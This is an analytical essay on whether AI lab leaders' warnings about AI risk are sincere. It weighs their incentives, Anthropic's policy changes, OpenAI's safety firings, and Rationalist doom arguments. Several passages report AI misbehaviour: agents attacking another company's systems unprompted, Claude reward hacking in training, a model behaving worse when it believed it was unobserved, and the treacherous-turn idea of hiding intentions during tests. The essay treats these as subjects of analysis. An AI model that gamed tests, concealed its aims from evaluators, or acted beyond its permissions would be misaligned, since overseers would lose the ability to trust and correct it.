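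Altman is the hardest to judge, because his tone has changed the most. In 2023 he told the podcast StrictlyVC that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and he told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". That November, shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed him, he said in an interview that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct and that the best world ever lay ahead. His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction, and the only drawback it specifies is disruption to jobs. Two years later he agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down, and promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* portrays him and his competitors as acknowledging a possible catastrophe while racing towards more powerful systems.

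Altman could have changed his mind honestly each time. Millions of people used ChatGPT in 2023 without disaster, which might have reassured him, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 might have alarmed him again. But each change also suited OpenAI. In 2015 he wanted money from Musk, who was afraid of AI. In the spring of 2023 he wanted lawmakers to trust him, and in 2024 he wanted vast sums to build chip factories. By September 2026 most Americans wanted AI to slow down. Several of his former colleagues have accused him of telling people what they want to hear. His blog post of February 2015 is decent evidence that he believed in the danger then, but his later reassurances and warnings are equally poor guides to his beliefs.

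## Have the leaders acted on their warnings when it cost them?

A person can sincerely fear AI and still let self-interest affect what they do about it. Yoshua Bengio, the neural network pioneer, thinks this happened to him. In *Bengio* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers, he recalls playing down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe. He says he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to continue his research. He told himself that any risks were remote and that somebody would fix them in time.

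The leaders of the AI labs have stronger reasons to reach convenient conclusions than Bengio, who was a university professor, because they have companies, fortunes and thousands of employees to think about. Their fear may be real, but their interests may still affect how careful they think they are being, or how long they think they can wait. Their actions when caution conflicted with those interests are better evidence of this than more of their warnings.

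### The argument for building it first

Lab leaders who fear AGI usually defend building it with an argument that has four premises:

- Somebody will build AGI fairly soon, whatever any one lab does.
- How dangerous it is depends on who builds it and how.
- The people running this lab would be more careful than whoever would otherwise be ahead.
- One more competitor will not make the race so much faster that the added danger cancels the benefit.

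In 2015, Altman argued to Musk that someone other than Google should build AI first. Anthropic's founders later distrusted Altman much as he had distrusted Google. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the last two premises. Joining the race makes the world safer if:

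a × (R − C) > H

R is the chance of catastrophe if a careless lab is ahead, and C is the chance if a careful one is. Joining raises the chance that a careful lab is ahead by an amount a, but adds a risk H by making everyone hurry.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 30%, C is 10% and a is 20 percentage points. Joining then lowers the risk by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. If the extra hurry adds 2 points, joining is worthwhile. But if the founders overrate their carefulness and C is really 25%, joining lowers the risk by only 1 point, less than the hurry adds, and does more harm than good. The answer can therefore depend on how careful the founders are, which the bias blind spot makes hard for them to judge.

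Amodei's best reply is that Anthropic can make AI safer without winning. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a safety practice is workable and market pressure makes others copy it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A race to the top would lower R as well as C in the formula, because even the careless labs would become safer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar scaling policies soon after Anthropic.

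Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect on hiring but thinks the strategy encourages Anthropic's competitors to reach superintelligence sooner as well as to be safer. He considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Amodei partly agrees about the speed, writing that the strategy works best for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

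The bigger problem is that the argument can excuse almost anything that keeps a lab near the front. If careful people must be among the leaders, they must also raise billions of dollars, buy the chips and build the strongest models. They may have to drop a safety promise that their competitors have not made. Every lab can consider itself the careful one and reason this way about the others.

Some people extend the argument to critics of the labs. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes the worry that criticism from safety advocates will mostly discourage careful AI developers, and that reckless ones will build advanced AI first. It also describes the worry that campaigning for slower progress would betray friends at the labs whose goodwill is useful. Anyone who accepts both will find it hard to criticise a lab for going too fast.

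The argument works only if a lab sets a limit before it has a reason to ignore that limit. Amodei offers one, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But the people who would have to reach that conclusion run a company that investors valued at $1.5 trillion in November 2026.

It is also hard to tell a lab that sincerely follows the argument from one that only wants to make money, since both would raise capital and try to stay ahead. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the two would act differently, such as when a lab can give up money it doesn't need to stay competitive, or when a promise it made has become a burden.

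### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company explained this in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, when it had begun to offer Claude to customers. In the meantime OpenAI had released ChatGPT and become the best-known AI company. The delay may have cost Anthropic a lot of money. But few people in 2022 knew how popular a chatbot would be, and Google was also holding one back, so the founders probably thought they were giving up much less. The decision is good evidence that they were willing to let a competitor go first, but weaker evidence that they would have done so however much they expected to lose.

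In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, so Anthropic had not invented the danger. In June the company also put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with added safeguards, so it had given up about two months of wider sales. A company that cared only about profit might have waited too, since customers who used the model for crime could have exposed it to lawsuits and angered the government.

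Anthropic had less to gain commercially from its dispute with the Pentagon. According to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's principles and business, Anthropic wanted a written promise that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance at home or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and Anthropic lost a $200 million contract. That was only about 2% of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but the Pentagon also threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, which could have frightened off other customers. Anthropic accepted a real risk, but the dispute was about how people might misuse AI, so it provides little evidence of what the company would do to avoid losing control of AI.

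Amodei has also rejected advice about the company's image. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, describes a meeting early in 2026 at which a director suggested a publicity campaign about AI's benefits, such as new drugs. Amodei immediately refused because he thought the matter was too close to a question of human survival. Anthropic later ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with gloomy scenes, including a row of gravestones. One investor said Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. The refusal suggests he takes the danger seriously, but the advertisement also promoted Anthropic as the company willing to ask hard questions.

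In October 2026 Amodei gave his own list of Anthropic's costly decisions in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy campaigner. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints and discusses the reply. Besides the decisions about Mythos and the Pentagon, Amodei mentioned strict filters against helping anyone make biological weapons, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for SB 53, California's AI safety law. He said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of the law when regulating AI was very unpopular.

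Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive but thinks that in several cases other considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to make them. Amodei also published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares governments to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. Publishing an essay does a company little harm unless it angers someone powerful.

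### The founders' money

The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites a Forbes estimate that each owns about 1.8% of the company. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, each pledge was worth about $5.4 billion.

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public that November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If a founder still had the same 1.8%, the stake would be worth $27 billion. Giving away 80% would leave $5.4 billion, as much as the whole pledge had been worth nine months earlier. New shares will have reduced the founders' stakes, but the founders will still be extremely rich if they fulfill their pledges.

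The pledge is not legally binding, and rich people often put off giving. Dario Amodei is more likely than most to follow through because he was giving to charity long before he was rich. Transformer reports that Jack Clark has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and that Benjamin Mann wrote a 2019 blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has sharply criticised effective altruism, mostly expects Anthropic's employees to keep their promises.

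If the founders keep their pledge, greed becomes a much less plausible motive, but other kinds of self-interest can still affect their judgment. A founder who plans to give $20 billion to good causes still has a reason to want the company to grow, and it may feel like a better reason than wanting to spend the money on themselves. The founders also keep their power over how people build AI, which they care about more than most rich people do.

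Donations from Anthropic employees could also create a problem for the company's critics. Karnofsky has noted that many employees have friends in the AI safety community, and that employee donations could become a major source of money for the organisations that might review the company's safety claims. The evaluator METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Other safety groups have no published policy on gifts from lab employees.

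### From not racing to leading

Because he feared AI, Amodei was willing to speed it up even before Anthropic existed. Hao reports that when Amodei pushed for GPT-3, he thought OpenAI should enlarge its language model as fast as possible but delay its release, so that it would have time to make the model safe before competitors caught up. According to the profile that 凤凰网 translated, his safety team worried before training began that GPT-3 might turn out to be an AGI. Their concern delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI by several months.

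This is strong evidence that the fear was real, because it inconvenienced his employer. It also shows a risk of building first, since Amodei helped create OpenAI's lead but did not control what the company did with it. In June 2020 OpenAI announced it would sell access to GPT-3, and according to Hao, the people who objected came to feel they had never had a real say. Other labs took more interest in large language models, and the time Amodei had hoped to gain for safety began to shrink.

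After leaving OpenAI, he described a more modest plan. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2022, he said Anthropic needed models close to the best available so that it could study their dangers, but shouldn't race ahead or build bigger models than everyone else. In *Core Views*, the company wrote that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". A month later, TechCrunch reported on a pitch to investors in which Anthropic said it planned to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day.

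Such a model might have been ordinary by the time Anthropic finished it, so the pitch did not strictly break the promise. But the company's goal had clearly changed by 2026. Calvin complained that Anthropic, after a White House agreement on AI, had said "you can't do safety from second place". Yet Amodei wrote in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. If he is right, staying in second place would have been a viable choice, and much closer to what Anthropic had told people in 2022.

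The most serious reversal was Anthropic's change to its 2023 responsible scaling policy, which had set a limit that the argument for building first lacks. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic announced a new version, whose development Karnofsky had led. It dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic argued that a lab that holds back alone loses ground to less responsible competitors. In a post on LessWrong, Karnofsky favoured getting companies to take more safety measures "that don't slow them down".

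The reason for the change follows from the argument for building first, so it could be entirely sincere. But Anthropic already had careless competitors in 2023. For more than two years, the promise helped it recruit worried researchers and impress lawmakers, while its models were probably too weak for the promise to restrict it much. It dropped the promise when keeping it was becoming a burden, months before it reached the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This is the pattern to expect if self-interest has affected the founders' judgment, though they might also have learned from experience that unilateral promises don't work.

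Calvin included the new policy in a list of nine complaints. Mowshowitz summarises how Amodei answered them:

| What Calvin criticised | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business that began before his September call to slow down |
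| The end of unilateral commitments to stop; a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules for models used inside the company | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
| A letter to Congress that blamed Claude's hacking of strangers on a "misconfiguration"; the remark about second place; a draft bill that would override many state AI laws | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei accepted responsibility for the mistakes in the last row. Admitting errors in public makes a leader easier to trust. His answer about ordinary business is less convincing, because buying computing power and using AI to speed up AI research are the activities he says are dangerous. They may have been normal for an AI company, but nobody forced Anthropic to do them.

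### What OpenAI promised its safety staff

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control superintelligence. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but no share of later purchases. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 2.5% of the total after three years.

OpenAI did not give its alignment team the computing power it had promised. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sutskever and Leike had both resigned that month, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot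 more to do, and that it was committed to doing it. This case is unusually easy to judge because OpenAI chose the number itself. To keep the promise, it only had to give alignment researchers chips that its product teams also wanted, which did not require falling behind Google.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it would not go public that year. According to 虎嗅网, Altman said going public would be unwise while work on safety and alignment was unfinished. Anthropic continued to prepare its own public offering. OpenAI might also have had commercial reasons to wait, and it could still raise money privately, but waiting gave Anthropic the chance to reach public investors first.

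On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, but that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. All three feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

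Altman had just promised that outside evaluators would have the same access as employees. If Korbak's account is correct, OpenAI punished someone for helping to provide the scrutiny that Altman said he wanted. A company with dangerous technology does need rules about what employees share, and outsiders can't judge who was right without seeing what the researchers sent.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

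### What would slowing down cost?

Amodei made the most prominent call for a slowdown on 12 September. He explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two things had changed his mind. AI was progressing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, unprompted. Amodei thought every lab should behave as though this had happened to it.

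He proposed that labs give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments seek an international agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to 虎嗅网, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the general idea. Their support was easy to give because the other two steps depended on governments.

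Calling for a joint slowdown requires little sacrifice even from Amodei, who wrote that a coordinated plan would let labs do the work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The call is still useful evidence that Anthropic wants more than growth, because a company that wanted only to grow would prefer no slowdown. It does not show whether Anthropic would slow down alone.

Amodei said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research, but it means waiting until the models are powerful, when the companies are also most valuable and have the most to lose by stopping.

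In his November essay, Amodei described some steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said it used the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it to improve the abilities of later ones. He proposed a law that would make the whole industry wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

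Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate how much delay these steps would cause. Applying the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. Putting off pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

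These are medians from one group's model, and Lifland warns that the uncertainty is large. They still help to distinguish how far a delay sets a company back from how much safer it makes everyone else. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right that Anthropic gave up a large part of its lead, even if the world gained only a few days. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic was willing to make a sacrifice than that AI development really slowed. The delay also helped protect a valuable product from theft, and Amodei revealed it less than two weeks after Anthropic sold its shares.

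The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous abilities, a figure Häggström considers optimistic, the waits would add at most 84 days in total.

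Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress. Anthropic is behaving fairly consistently if Amodei's estimate is right, but its sacrifices are far too small if Lifland's is. Amodei's optimism is also worth a great deal of money to his company.

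### Calls to reject the labs

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its promises and lobbying for rules that suit it.

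More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Geoffrey Irving, who had helped persuade DeepMind to build large language models; the psychologist Steven Pinker; and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also names Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos and belongs to a movement that wants AI to advance faster. The signatories agree that Anthropic does not deserve its reputation, but people with such different views are unlikely to share one theory about AI risk. Some of them run technology companies, so self-interest may affect their judgment too.

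The charge of racing is strong, since Amodei accepts that Anthropic's lead speeds up the field. The charge that the company changed its promises quietly is less fair, at least for the February policy, which Anthropic announced and Karnofsky defended in public. In his November essay, Amodei answers the main accusation by insisting that the race to the top "does not mean rushing to build safe AI" before others build unsafe AI. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite many mistakes. The signatories could reply that competitors have to respond to Anthropic's speed, however it describes its strategy.

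In his open letter of 8 October, Bengio asked employees who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. Amodei's view leads to the opposite advice, because if the danger depends on the choices of the people building AI, careful people should be among them. This is the argument for building first applied to a single job, and it has the same weakness, which is that an employee can always find a reason why the next person would be worse. But following Bengio's advice would leave the labs with fewer people willing to object or to tell outsiders what is happening.

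Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". He also thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck. He does not accuse the leaders of lying or greed.

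If Benton is right, replacing Amodei or Altman with someone equally frightened would change little, because the new leader would face the same competitors. Benton's argument would also explain why Anthropic gave up its promise to stop even if other labs continued, and now asks the government to restrain them all. A rule that binds every lab would hurt the company much less than a promise that binds only itself.

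## Are the leaders' beliefs Rationalist, or only similar?

Fearing AI does not make someone a Rationalist, any more than fearing war makes someone a pacifist. The movement's best-known writers on AI hold five positions that many other worried people do not:

- People should state their beliefs as probabilities and revise them when evidence arrives.
- The right action is the one with the best expected consequences.
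- A superintelligence would kill everyone by default, unless somebody solves a very hard problem first.
- Engineers cannot make it safe by trial and error, because nobody would survive the first serious error.
- Governments should halt its development.

Individual Rationalists differ. The second position is more typical of effective altruists. The fifth is fairly new, and Yudkowsky himself spent years hoping to build a friendly superintelligence. Scott Alexander thinks disaster is much less likely than Yudkowsky does.

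Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI defend the last three positions in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow an AI rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers are good enough, but nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system will end up with. Those goals may differ from what the trainers rewarded, just as evolution favored human ancestors who ate energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. They think a superintelligence with strange aims would take the resources that people need to live. Any safety method would have to work the first time on a system strong enough to resist correction, so Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop anyone from building one.

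They do not claim to know when or how the disaster would happen. They compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube in hot water will melt, which is easy even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go.

| Position | Yudkowsky and Soares | Dario Amodei | Sam Altman | Elon Musk | Demis Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States probabilities | Yes, and treat disaster as nearly certain | Yes, up to 25% | Rarely | Yes, 10% to 20% | Declines to give a number |
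| Expected-value ethics | Largely | Largely, at least in his giving | Little sign | Some sign | Little sign |
| Doom by default | Yes | No | Came close in 2015 | No | No |
| Distrusts trial and error | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, when discussing regulation | Partly |
| Supports a halt | Yes, by treaty | No, but wants a slower pace | No, but backs a slower pace | Signed a 2023 call for a moratorium | No, but would prefer a slower pace |

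### Odds and ethics

People who aren't Rationalists can easily copy the habit of stating odds. At a conference in March 2024, Musk put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10% or 20% and said he was agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton, who is not a Rationalist. Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he had no number, because giving one would imply a precision nobody has. He did say the risk was above zero and probably not negligible. A Rationalist would answer that even a rough number is clearer than "not negligible", which could mean 2% or 40%.

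Amodei gives numbers, but in his November 2026 essay Amodei objects to people who imagine AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how people build it. As a formula, his view is:

chance of catastrophe = q × C + (1 − q) × R

Here q is the chance that careful people build the first very powerful AI, C is the chance of catastrophe if they do, and R is the chance of catastrophe if careless people build it first. If C is 2% and R is 40%, which are invented numbers, raising q from 50% to 90% lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 21% to about 6%.

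Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the formula but use very different numbers. If C is 95% and R is 99%, the same change lowers the danger only from 97% to about 95%. So Amodei reasons about probability much as they do. He reaches a different conclusion because he thinks careful people can learn to make AI safe, while they think nobody is close to knowing how.

Amodei's ethics are also close to the movement's, or at least to effective altruism's. In 2009 he was comparing charities by the cost of preventing a death. Anthropic's first stated value, to "make decisions that maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", is consistent with longtermism. But his public case for giving money away is more conventional. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reports that he criticised rich people in the technology industry for a "cynical and nihilistic" belief that philanthropy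 is useless. His examples of success were the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US government's AIDS programme, neither of which originated in effective altruism.

In 2022, Musk recommended a book on longtermism by William MacAskill and called it a close match for his own philosophy. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that Altman had called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement". Hassabis usually explains his work by its benefits to science and medicine and says little about moral theory.

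### Doom by default

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei tells readers to avoid "doomerism". He uses the word for both the belief that doom is inevitable and "quasi-religious" thinking about AI. He complains that some of the least sensible people got the most attention in 2023 and 2024, and that they demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

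Amodei then sets out the argument for default doom, in which an AI trained on many tasks learns to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them. He says the argument is at least twenty years old but does not name Yudkowsky, with whom he debated it in 2013. He thinks its supporters have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and that they assume an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models pick up many humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training seems to strengthen some of these. He also criticizes Rationalists in their own vocabulary, saying that people who do not build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat stories turn out to be wrong.

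Amodei fears that an AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve extinction because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game it can win only by killing the other players. He thinks there is a real chance of something like this, but he denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is probable.

Some Rationalists reply that they have argued at length for single-mindedness rather than quietly assuming it. They expect any system that becomes very good at getting things done to act increasingly as if it had consistent goals, however many characters it can imitate. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects AI to become more coherent as it takes on longer tasks. He has the stronger argument about current models, which do behave like a mixture of characters, but these models are weak evidence about the superintelligence that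 Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about.

Of the four leaders, Altman has come closest to Yudkowsky's argument. In his February 2015 blog post, he wrote that a superhuman machine could kill everyone without being evil. It might be indifferent to people and wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could use the resources people depend on. Bostrom calls this idea instrumental convergence. Altman's 2024 and 2025 essays are mostly about the benefits of AI.

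Musk accepts that AI is dangerous but rejects one of the premises behind that belief. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be one that tried to understand the universe, because it would find a world with people more interesting than one without them. But an AI could find people interesting and still keep only a few of them in a laboratory. Yudkowsky made a similar mistake in 1997, when he assumed that a superintelligence would discover what was right and do it.

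### Learning from mistakes

Amodei's plan for making AI safe depends on experiments. In one he describes, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in its training exercises, but some made cheating possible. Claude cheated, then began to misbehave in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that it should cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the exercises. It seems unlikely that anyone would have found this remedy by reasoning alone. But the researchers had time to find it only because the model was too weak to do serious damage.

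He also reports evidence that supports the Rationalists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a model's internals so that it believed nobody was testing it, it behaved worse. Amodei accepts that a misaligned model might behave well during testing to hide its intentions, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. He hopes that looking inside models will reveal what tests of their behaviour miss.

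Altman has more faith in trial and error. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), he argued that OpenAI should release increasingly powerful systems gradually, so that society could adapt and the company could learn from its mistakes. Hassabis has warned against moving fast and breaking things, but he favours careful scientific work rather than the proof in advance that MIRI wanted. Musk's rocket company learns from prototypes that explode, but his view of AI resembles Yudkowsky's. He told US state governors in 2017 that AI was a rare case in which regulators had to act before anything went wrong, because afterwards would be too late.

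Amodei's views on stopping AI have changed during 2026. In January he wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because other companies or authoritarian states would continue. In July he signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, according to Fortune (2026), and in September he wrote that companies must slow down.

He had allowed for this in the January essay, which gives a "decent chance" that much stronger action will be necessary at some point, depending on better evidence of danger. By September he thought that evidence had arrived. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for most technologies, but Yudkowsky and Soares reject it for AI, because an AI that removed all doubt about the danger might also be able to stop anyone from responding.

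Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses Amodei of trying to "look like a sensible middle ground" and of attacking anyone who speaks too plainly. The charge has some basis in Amodei's essay, where he objects to doomerism partly because he thinks it is wrong and partly because it caused a political backlash. Judging by his record since 2013, his rejection of the movement's most extreme conclusion appears sincere, but it is also politically useful.

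### Older sources of the fear

Amodei complains that doomers use language from science fiction, but his essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, and he headed the section on losing control with a line spoken by HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. People imagined dangerous machines long before Yudkowsky was born. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers exterminate humanity.

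Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that once machines could think, they would probably not take long to surpass people, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He credited the idea to Samuel Butler's 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon*.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, described the intelligence explosion in 1965. An ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky has often credited Good with the idea. Good was also a leading advocate of Bayesian statistics, so he combined two of the Rationalists' main interests more than forty years before LessWrong. A person who learned to fear AI from him would sound a lot like a Rationalist without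 having met one. But Good's recommendation was different, and he begins the same paper by saying that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early.

Fiction seems to have influenced at least two of the lab leaders. Hassabis's idea of a secluded team of scientists drew partly on *Ender's Game*. In June 2014, two months before he recommended *Superintelligence*, Musk told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on a possible danger, and mentioned the *Terminator* films. He had already talked to Hassabis by then, so his fear had several sources.

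One early source of Amodei's beliefs was "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy. Amodei read it when it came out and says it had "a profound impact" on him. Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups cause the kind of destruction that once required a state. The essay is a better explanation for Amodei's fear that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons than for his fear of losing control of AI. Joy was not a Rationalist, but he had become alarmed after a conversation with Ray Kurzweil, whose books also influenced Legg. Amodei and the Rationalists therefore have some influences in common, so when they share an idea, one did not necessarily learn it from the other.

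Hinton is the clearest example of someone who reached the same fear by another route. *The New Yorker* described a conversation he had with Bostrom at a scientific meeting in 2015. Hinton had heard the argument from Bostrom, one of its best advocates, but he expected human-level AI to be many decades away and said he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

Hinton changed his mind in early 2023 after comparing the latest language models with the brain. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share all of it by copying numbers, whereas people have to teach one another slowly through language. He concluded that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence and could surpass it soon. He reached this view through his own research, so his estimate is fairly independent evidence of danger. It also shows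 that a lab leader who says he fears AI because he has seen what it can do may be telling the truth, even if he knows many Rationalists.

In his November essay, Amodei says that he joined the field in 2014 to speed up medical research, "quickly came to understand" the risks, and was working on them by 2016. This may all be accurate, but it omits his earlier exposure to arguments about AI risk. By 2014 he had listened to Karnofsky and Tallinn argue about AI wiping out humanity, and had spent at least one evening debating the subject with Yudkowsky.

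### Playing down effective altruism

On 28 March 2025, *WIRED* published an article about Anthropic by Steven Levy. When Levy raised effective altruism, Daniela Amodei said she was not the expert on it, did not "identify with that terminology", and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell said she had met effective altruists at the company, "but it's not a theme of the organization".

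Many effective altruists found this hard to believe, because Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky and Dario Amodei was one of the earliest people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. One critic accepted that the Amodeis could choose not to use the label, but thought it dishonest to suggest that Anthropic had no strong ties to the movement. The critic argued that the company could have said many of its staff were motivated by the movement's principles, and that being evasive about facts anyone could check made it harder to trust Anthropic when the stakes were higher.

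Others defended the two women, or at least sympathised with them. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist thought the quotations gave a misleading picture of the company, but pointed out that journalists look for a person's most damaging remark. The employee considered Anthropic far closer to effective altruism than almost any other large company, but much less close than an organisation that belongs to the movement. Some people disliked seeing the Amodeis' critics quote Daniela's wedding website.

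That description fits the evidence better than either woman's remark. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruist conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice the combined total from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab, but a small share of Anthropic's staff.

Daniela Amodei later gave a more accurate answer. She compared herself to someone who shares some of a political ideology but does not belong to a party. This fairly describes how many people relate to effective altruism, which has no membership. She also conceded that she shares some of its ideas, which she had not done in her answer to *WIRED*. Her critics suspected that mockery of the first answer had forced her to change it, and they may be right.

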